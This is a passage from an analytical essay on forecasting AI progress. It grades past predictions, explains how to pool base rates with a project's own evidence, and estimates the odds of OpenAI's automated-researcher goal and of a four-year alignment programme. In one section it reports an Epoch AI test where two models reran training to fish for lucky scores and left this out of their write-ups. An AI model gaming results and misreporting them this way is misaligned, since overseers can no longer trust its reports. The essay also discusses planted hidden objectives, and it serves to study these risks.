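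Todd thinks he underestimated progress for two reasons. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the past year would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress in percentage points, although on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. His forecast for FrontierMath was 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

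### AI 2027

Some of the boldest inside views are detailed enough to check. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027, with numbers for many dates along the way.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85%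 by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

The authors estimate that overall progress ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, but that figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, a defensible choice that made their own scenario look worse. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, the pace was 104% of the trajectory their model implied, or 66% of the one in a chart they had published with an error in it.

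In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two gradings aren't strictly comparable, because the later one left out the old benchmark and computing predictions. The AI Futures Project also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, China had by then merged its leading AI projects and was investing heavily in computing power, but neither seemed to have happened. According to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion by September, far above the $38 billion that the scenario gave its leading company.

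Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their predicted dates later over 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than give it up.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large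 by November.

An event given a 4% chance can still happen. The update also rests on one organisation's estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range. If the figure were 1.3 times, the update would look much less dramatic. Still, forecasters who update their published dates every few months and say when their model failed are easier to score than those who predict only once.

### *Situational Awareness* and biological anchors

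*Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Its forecasts about technology and money have held up well. Computing power and algorithms have improved at about the pace he projected, and companies have invested more than he expected. His rough projection of about $100 billion a year in AI revenue looked too high in spring 2026, but Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that by July.

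Aschenbrenner's forecasts about politics and competition have done worse. He expected models with freely downloadable weights to fall behind, which would leave American companies with a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models of this kind were an estimated three to six months behind the leaders and much cheaper. The best models are still proprietary, but his argument for treating algorithms as state secrets depended on a longer lead. The US government also hasn't started the AGI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028, though it still has time.

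Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors, which she drafted at Open Philanthropy in 2020, is harder to judge because its median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, based on how much a human brain or evolution had used, and then when someone could afford that much. In 2022, she moved her own median to about 2040. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks public AI forecasts, follows 12 of her predictions. She has done very well at short-range forecasting, placing third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey. But she didn't need biological anchors to forecast a benchmark a year ahead, so her ranking is weak evidence about that model's accuracy.

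### The heads of AI companies

Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both named dates for very capable AI that fall in 2025 or 2026.

Musk's prediction came due first. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. That didn't happen in 2025, and his next date, the end of 2026, is less than four weeks away. Even Lifland and his co-authors, who are among the most bullish forecasters, say an AI that can do all white-collar work is still in the future, with a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

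In October 2024, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Since 2026 was his earliest date, he will not have been wrong if the year ends without it.

Amodei was more definite about coding. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code at Anthropic, according to Wiblin. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that the share had passed 90% in September, 18 months after the forecast. His forecast was about code in general, and the rest of the industry was even further behind it.

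Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, which still made them more accurate than superforecasters or most researchers. This seems right for the 18 months he scored, but progress was unusually fast then, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would have done well. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Under the same rule, the latest date would have been 1987, ten years before it happened.

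Sceptics have been no more accurate. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of public forecasts with their outcomes, includes a 2023 forecast by Jessica Taylor, who doubted that by 2025 AI would be able to write 20 words containing specified patterns of repetition. She later marked herself wrong.

### Accuracy by type of forecast

These records cover very different kinds of question, and the size and direction of the errors depend on the kind:

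| Type of forecast | Record | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark a year ahead | AI Digest medians close on three of five, and 20 points off at worst | Small, in either direction |
| Benchmark several years ahead | Experts gave an average of 24.6% to the results that occurred | Too low |
| Companies' AI revenue | Median of $16 billion against $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Wider economic effects | Most forecasters rightly expected little change in GDP and employment by 2026 | Small so far |
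| Government action | No merger of China's AI projects and no American AGI project yet | Too early |
| Hard research problems | Medians of 2054 and 2066, but AI solved hundreds of important open problems in 2026 | Decades too late |
| Date of AGI | About 59% of the 1972 dates have passed | Too early then, unknown now |
| Safety | Three scorable questions in the AI Digest survey | Too few to tell |

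Benchmark scores are the easiest to predict because they have a recent trend and a fixed scale, and companies work hard to raise them. Revenue has a trend too, but it depends on how many customers find the product useful, and that changed suddenly when agents became reliable. Decisions by politicians and investors have no trend to extrapolate. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, found that its own forecasts were also weakest in these two areas. Counting partial hits as half, its predictions scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Most of its misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later.

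The record of predictions is thinnest for safety. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 30% for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and 65% for a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than guessing 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so that question can't be resolved.

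These ratings measure what models could do if misused or left unsupervised, not whether developers have made the models reliable. The forecasts in the table are therefore little help in predicting whether a project could meet Superalignment's goal.

### Who keeps the score

Many of these grades come from the forecasters themselves. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. The choice matters more for its newest ten predictions, where two full hits and five partial hits give either 20% or 45%. The report publishes its reasons for the grades and never rewrites a prediction afterwards, so readers who find the grading generous can redo it. The AI Futures Project also publishes its calculations.

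Forecasters who grade their own predictions also choose which ones to grade. Predictions with a number and a date are easier to grade, and they tend to be about capabilities and money. Vaguer claims about how governments will react or whether a model can be trusted are left out. A forecaster can therefore score well without grading the claims that matter most to their argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Levermore graded other people's forecasts, which removes one of these problems. But Levermore still had to decide for himself whether AI could write a "high marks" school essay in early 2023, and he decided it couldn't.

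### Short forecasts and long ones

A good forecasting record over one year does not yet show whose dates for AGI to trust, so nobody can settle the argument about AGI by pointing to the better forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks was close to zero. Skill may still carry over to long-run forecasts, but this tournament was a weak test of that because the participants differed very little in accuracy and the questions covered only two or three years.

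The tournament's next large batch of answers comes in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and experts at 9%. If he says yes, both groups will have been badly wrong, though the experts less so.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for a usable record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from. Most were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. Often there was also no simple baseline to compare them with, so it was hard to tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

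The 2016 survey comes closest to testing whether accurate short-range forecasts predict accurate long-range ones, because the same people made both. They were about right on how many of the 32 milestones AI would reach within six and a half years. Their median forecast for theorems was 50 years, but AI needed about ten. Someone checking the survey in 2023 would have had good reason to trust its longer-range forecasts, including the one for theorems, which was about 40 years too long.

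## Combining the base rate with the project's own evidence

Neither the outside view nor the inside view has been accurate enough on AI for a forecaster to rely on it alone. The rate at which people settled mathematical conjectures stopped applying in 2026, and Herbert Simon, who had inside knowledge of the best program of his day, was off by thirty years in his chess forecast. A forecaster with both a base rate and a detailed case for a particular project needs a way to combine them into one probability.

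### Pooling two probabilities

Suppose that the record of similar projects gives a 20% chance of success and the project's own evidence gives 70%. One way to combine them is to take a weighted average on the log-odds scale. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and 70% is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The natural logarithms of these odds are −1.39 and 0.85. If *w* is the weight on the inside view,

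log-odds of the forecast = *w* × 0.85 + (1 − *w*) × (−1.39).

With equal weights this comes to −0.27. Converting back, the odds are e^−0.27, or 0.76, and the probability is 0.76 / 1.76, or 43%.

| Weight on the inside view | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 30% |
| One half | 43% |
| Three quarters | 57% |

A plain average would give 45% at equal weights, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. It matters when one of the numbers is close to 0 or 100%. For example, the plain average of 1% and 50% is about 25%, while the log-odds average is 9%. On the log-odds scale, 1% is a much stronger claim than 10%, which is right if whoever said 1% had good grounds for it. If they said it carelessly, it makes the forecast too low. An input of exactly zero gives a log-odds forecast of zero at any weight, so forecasters should not use zero.

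### What justifies a weight

The weight on the project's own evidence plays the same role as the correlation in Kahneman and Tversky's publisher example, which determined how far the publisher should trust his hunches. The best justification for a weight is therefore a track record, because a forecaster who has made many pairs of estimates, one from the base rate and one from the project's evidence, can check which weight would have scored best.

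Suppose that the outside view gave 20% and the inside view 70% on each of ten past questions, and six of the ten events happened. Combined forecasts of 57%, which put more weight on the inside view, would have had a Brier score of 0.24, better than the 0.33 for forecasts of 30%, which put more weight on the outside view. If only four had happened, the 30% forecasts would have scored better, with 0.25 against 0.27. Ten questions are too few to show which weighting is better, and hardly anyone has even ten for projects like these.

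When there is no track record to check, the forecaster can ask whether the people behind the inside view get quick feedback on their predictions. Someone who predicts benchmark scores finds out within a year whether the method works. The AI Digest respondents, for example, were close on three of five benchmarks. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on aligning systems much smarter than people. An inside view tested by quick feedback deserves perhaps half the weight or more, and one without it perhaps a quarter or less.

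A forecast should also account for people's stake in the answer. OpenAI's researchers know more about their agents than any outsider does, but they also have the most to gain if an automated researcher looks close. It often helps to use an interested party's measurements and ignore its conclusion. OpenAI's finding that agents complete 35% of half-day to one-day tasks unaided is more useful than its announcement that it has a research intern.

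The AI Futures Project has published its reasons for how it weights its evidence, which few forecasters do. It makes three estimates of when an automated coder will arrive, each by extrapolating a different trend: the speed-up that AI gives programmers, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and the revenue of the leading AI company. It gives the speed-up the most weight because it is clearer how large a speed-up an automated coder would imply than what task length or revenue it would imply. Task length is easier to measure than the speed-up, and revenue is the least direct sign of coding ability.

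### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling the inside and outside views assumes that the inside view doesn't already account for the base rate. If a forecaster started from the 20% base rate and moved to 70% after looking at the project, then 70% is the final estimate. Averaging it with 20% would count the base rate twice.

A forecaster who worked this way can still check the size of the adjustment. Going from odds of 0.25 to odds of 2.33 multiplies them by about nine, which is justified only if the project's evidence was about nine times as likely to appear in a project that will succeed as in one that will fail. A working prototype might be that strong, but a talented team and ample funding are much weaker evidence, because many failed projects had both.

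The same evidence can also be counted twice when several methods share their inputs. Kokotajlo was struck that all three of the AI Futures Project's methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident. But he supplied the guesses for all three, the same forecasting model turned each guess into a date, and all three trends rise whenever a better AI model comes out. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. The agreement is some evidence, but much weaker than agreement between three separate teams would be.

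### Correcting for the pace so far

An inside view that contains dates can be adjusted as those dates pass. The AI Futures Project does this with *AI 2027*, which by its August grading was coming true at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The scenario began in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the correction takes the automated coder's date as the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years later. At 75% of the pace, the same distance takes longer:

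2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.75 = 2027.6, or the middle of 2027.

At 60%, the answer is 2028.2, or early 2028. Kokotajlo gave the 75% figure very little weight, using it to move his forecast one month earlier than his model's output.

The correction assumes that the remaining progress will happen at the same speed as the progress so far. That is reasonable for computing power or revenue, but less safe for a milestone that depends on something the early predictions didn't cover, such as whether people can trust an agent's work without checking it. The correction also assumes that the scenario includes every necessary step, so it doesn't account for any that were left out.

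The same arithmetic applied to OpenAI's schedule gives a date that depends on when the forecaster counts the research intern as having arrived. OpenAI allowed about 11 months for the intern and 29 months for the researcher. If the intern arrived on time, the pace is 100% and the researcher is due in March 2028. In March 2026, the press described the intern as a system that works autonomously on tasks of a few days. If such a system arrives only in March 2027, the first stage will have taken 17 months, and the whole schedule becomes 29 × 17 / 11, or about 45 months, which ends in July 2029. Both dates are weakly supported because they rest on one milestone.

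Lifland also allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. His own median at the time was 2030, because he expected unknown problems, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. If 2030 means the middle of that year, his forecast was about 40% longer than the model's, counting from April 2025. He has also lengthened the newer model's forecast, but by less, because he and his colleagues have tested it more thoroughly.

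Halstead also found the new model too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. One of his specific worries was that the agents' honesty and judgment might improve more slowly than their technical skill.

### AI that does AI research

The best reason to distrust base rates from earlier AI programmes is that AI has begun to do part of the research. Those rates come from a time when people did the research, and a year of effort produced roughly as much as it had the year before. If AI now does much of the work, a project can get more research done before its deadline than the Fifth Generation project did in the same number of months.

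Anthropic has published the boldest figure, estimating that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's six-level scale. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

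Claude therefore graded its own contribution, and the 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at the old speed, the whole would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The same arithmetic limits the gain from any partial automation, because the work people still do takes time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* similarly reports that tasks that resist automation may take up a growing share of OpenAI researchers' time.

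Two estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research are fairly close. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast. METR, which had access to the company, estimated about twice the historical rate (1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, though METR has less of a stake in it than Anthropic.

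Anthropic also had Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions and compared its choices with the researchers' own. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is more direct evidence about an automated researcher than the share of code Claude writes, because it concerns judgment. But companies choose which of their internal experiments to publish, and METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI's contributions to research lean toward successes.

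Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI has taken over useful parts of the work without yet shortening the whole process. Google may also have been more cautious in a safety document than in an interview. The safety report deserves more weight because it comes with an assessment.

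A test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), comes closest to what an automated researcher would have to do. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

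GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique also slowed training, and correcting for this and for reruns that exploited luck reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models recognised in their working notes that this would inflate the result, but neither made this clear in its write-up.

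Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still didn't match it. This suggests that coming up with the idea and carrying it out were both difficult.

This test is limited evidence because it used only one human method, and Epoch AI picked a method that had worked. Most ideas that human researchers try don't work, so a person with the same brief and computing budget might well have failed too. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Still, the criteria for the March 2028 goal require a whole project, which the 2026 models did badly on, whereas Anthropic's 26% mostly describes work that people had already broken into tasks.

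So a speed-up of between 1.3 and 2 seems a fair reading of the evidence for a leading lab, with more doubt about whether it extends to finding new methods. A forecaster can convert a speed-up into a new base rate by treating it as extra time. If a type of project succeeds by its deadline 25% of the time, and research now goes *g* times as fast, the adjusted rate is

1 − (1 − 0.25)^*g*.

The formula gives a 31% chance of success for a speed-up of 1.3 times, 44% for twice and 58% for three times. It crudely assumes that the chance of success is the same in every month of work. A trend in what agents can do already reflects whatever help AI gave to the people who built them, so a forecaster who extrapolates that trend for the inside view and also raises the base rate for the outside view counts the speed-up twice.

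### The March 2028 researcher

This forecast is for the strict event, in which OpenAI's system passes at least six of ten month-long research projects by 31 March 2028 and outside judges confirm it. About 16 months remain.

The strict success rate was 27% for the eleven earlier AI and alignment projects and 14% for those with deadlines set well ahead. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for OpenAI, so 25% is a reasonable compromise for the outside view. Whenever one of the eleven projects reached its goal, outsiders could see that it had, so this is in effect a rate for reaching the goal. Whether outsiders can confirm OpenAI's result is a separate step in the forecast.

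The inside view starts with the trend in the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete. According to The Next Web, that length has been doubling about every four months, after an earlier pace of every seven. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was about three hours. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is 5.7 doublings away, or 23 months at the fast pace and 40 at the slow one. If we start instead from OpenAI's description of an intern that handles tasks of about three days, a month of work is only 2.7 doublings away.

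| Starting point in October 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours, unaided | September 2028 | February 2030 |
| Three days, under human direction | September 2027 | May 2028 |

Only one of the four dates falls before the deadline, and it needs both the fast pace and the generous start.

Kokotajlo's simple model of coding speed-up, from August, gives a similar result. It starts from a current speed-up of 2 times, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and defines an automated coder as a speed-up of 20 times. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The doubling time is the weakest input. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, but staff probably overestimate, and the last model in the series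 was above the trend. The AI Futures Project corrects for that model and gets 3.5 months, which moves the date to November 2027. A reader of the post objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI could work without the programmers it is speeding up, and this objection is a strong one for an automated researcher.

In November, after METR's estimate, Lifland and his co-authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would easily pass the research test, which has a deadline three months later, so their view implies about a 65% chance of passing it. Given the one-in-four result from the trends and the poor results in Epoch AI's test, it seems fair to lower this to 45% for the chance that some company could have a system that passes in time.

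The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, and that somebody gets there, with no particular company in mind. So the inside view needs two more factors: an 85% chance that OpenAI is among the companies that have it, and a 90% chance that no pause or new regulation delays it past the deadline. Together,

0.45 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 34%.

Pooling 34% with the 25% base rate at equal weights gives 29%. The short horizon and measurable trends are reasons to rely on the project's own evidence, but much of the data comes from companies with a stake in the outcome, so equal weights seem right. There is perhaps a 75% chance that OpenAI would allow an adequate test or publish enough evidence, and multiplying by that lowers the forecast to 22%.

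| Input | Central value | Basis | Low and high values | Forecast at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 25% | Record of earlier projects, with judgement about which count | 14%, 38% | 17%, 27% |
| Some company could have the system in time | 45% | Judgement, from the trends and published forecasts | 25%, 65% | 16%, 27% |
| OpenAI is one of them | 85% | Judgement | 70%, 95% | 20%, 24% |
| No pause or rule delays it too long | 90% | Judgement; the 2026 pauses took about 25 days | 75%, 97% | 20%, 23% |
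| Weight on the inside view | 50% | Judgement | 25%, 75% | 20%, 24% |
| Outsiders can confirm it | 75% | Judgement | 50%, 95% | 15%, 28% |

The forecast ranges from 7% with every input at its low value to 52% with every input at its high value. The weight given to each view matters little here, although people argue about it most, because the two views are only nine percentage points apart. The question of confirmation matters more, and OpenAI could settle it by agreeing to an outside test.

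The probability that OpenAI will *announce* success by the deadline should be much higher, perhaps 70%, because the company would define success and measure it itself, as it did for the research intern.

### Events that should move the first forecast

To update on an event, the forecaster estimates how likely it is if OpenAI will reach the goal and how likely if OpenAI won't, then multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. The calculation below starts from the 29% chance of reaching the goal, before considering whether success would be confirmed. All the likelihoods are judgement calls.

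| Event | Likelihood if OpenAI will reach the goal | Likelihood if it won't | Forecast if the event happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2027, agents finish 70% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | 80% | 35% | 49% | 11% |
| By June 2027, an AI matches a human training method that it has never seen | 60% | 20% | 56% | 17% |
| By the end of 2027, OpenAI replaces the goal with an easier or later one | 20% | 50% | 14% | 40% |
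| During 2027, OpenAI stops its main training for more than three months in total | 5% | 15% | 12% | 32% |

The 70% in the top row is the projected figure for June if the rise from 13% in March to 35% in October continues at the same rate on the log-odds scale. The comparison would not be very useful unless OpenAI kept its method and mix of tasks steady.

The two rows about June 2027 overlap, since a better model would make both events more likely. If both happen, multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 74%, which is too high. An estimate near 60% would be more sensible.

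### A four-year alignment programme

Suppose a company starts a programme like Superalignment this month, with a deadline of December 2030. The programme succeeds if its researchers both detect and remove the bad habits planted for the test.

The right base rate to start from for alignment is one in seven, or 14%. OpenAI already had a method that scaled, which was a reason to raise the rate for the automated researcher, but there is no such reason for alignment. The two earlier failures in alignment are too few to justify lowering it.

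On the inside view, the programme can succeed only if it lasts. Superalignment lasted less than a year, and the Human Brain Project received only about half its planned funding. The 60% chance that the sponsor provides what it promised for four years is a judgement, and some people who have worked in company safety teams would call it too high.

Given that support, the chance of passing the test might be 50%. Three of four teams found the objective that Anthropic had hidden in a model in 2025, which is encouraging. But they had only one model to investigate, while this test requires 18 right answers out of 20 and then a repair. The inside view is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. It gets a quarter of the weight because forecasters have almost no track record on safety questions and the sponsor wants the programme to look promising. Pooling it with the base rate gives 17%.

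| Input | Central value | Basis | Low and high values | Forecast at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 14% | One of seven AI programmes with early deadlines | 7%, 27% | 10%, 28% |
| Sponsor keeps its promises for four years | 60% | Judgement | 40%, 85% | 15%, 19% |
| Programme passes, given support | 50% | Judgement | 25%, 75% | 14%, 20% |
| Weight on the inside view | 25% | Judgement | 0%, 50% | 14%, 21% |

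To achieve Superalignment's aim, the method must pass this test and also carry over to much more capable models. A rough estimate of the chance that it carries over is 31%, the rate at which drugs pass phase 2 trials. The analogy is loose, but nobody has a better number. Such models must also exist by the end of 2030, or the panel can only answer "not shown". Surveys of experts and the AI Futures Project differ by decades on when they will exist, and 50% is a guess between them. The chance of full success is then 0.17 × 0.31 × 0.5, or about 3%. If the chance of carrying over were 68%, as in the earlier example, the chance of full success would be about 6%.

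Davidson's model gives a separate check, again counting from 2015. After twelve years without success, and with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance that anyone solves the problem in the next four years is 4 / (12 + 99 + 4), or 3.5%. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, it is 11%. If we account for the field's growth by counting 2.5 trials a year, these chances rise to 7% and 17%. These forecasts cover everybody working on the problem, so the estimate for one programme should be lower, as the 3% estimate is.

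AI could help here as well. If it doubled the number of trials over the next four years, the last two figures would rise to 13% and 29%. Whether AI can speed up the work this way depends on how easily people can check the results. Epoch AI's staff could catch a model rerunning its training until luck improved the score, because the task had a score and they had the transcripts. An AI's report of progress on aligning its successors might be wrong or misleading in ways that no score would reveal. So a speed-up that is plausible for training methods should get much less weight in forecasts about alignment.

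Meeting the March 2028 goal would change this forecast too. It would raise the probability of much smarter systems by 2030, perhaps from 50% to 80%, and that alone would raise the 3% to about 4%. It would also leave the programme less time before its methods had to work.

The first year should show whether the sponsor is committed to the programme. Suppose an independent audit is 80% likely to find that the team received all of its promised computing power if the programme will pass its test, and 45% likely if it won't. That finding would raise the forecast of passing from 17% to 27%, and a shortfall would lower it to 7%. The head of the programme might be 15% likely to resign that year in a successful programme and 35% likely in an unsuccessful one. A resignation alone would then lower the forecast from 17% to 8%.

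The team could also run a pilot of the test by the end of 2028, using a smaller set of models and an outside group to plant the habits. A pass on the pilot might be 70% likely if the programme will go on to pass the full test and 20% likely if it won't. A pass would then raise the chance of passing the full test to 42%, and a fail would lower it to 7%. Even after a pass, the chance of solving the larger problem by December 2030 would be only about 6%, because the pilot provides little evidence about models that don't exist yet.
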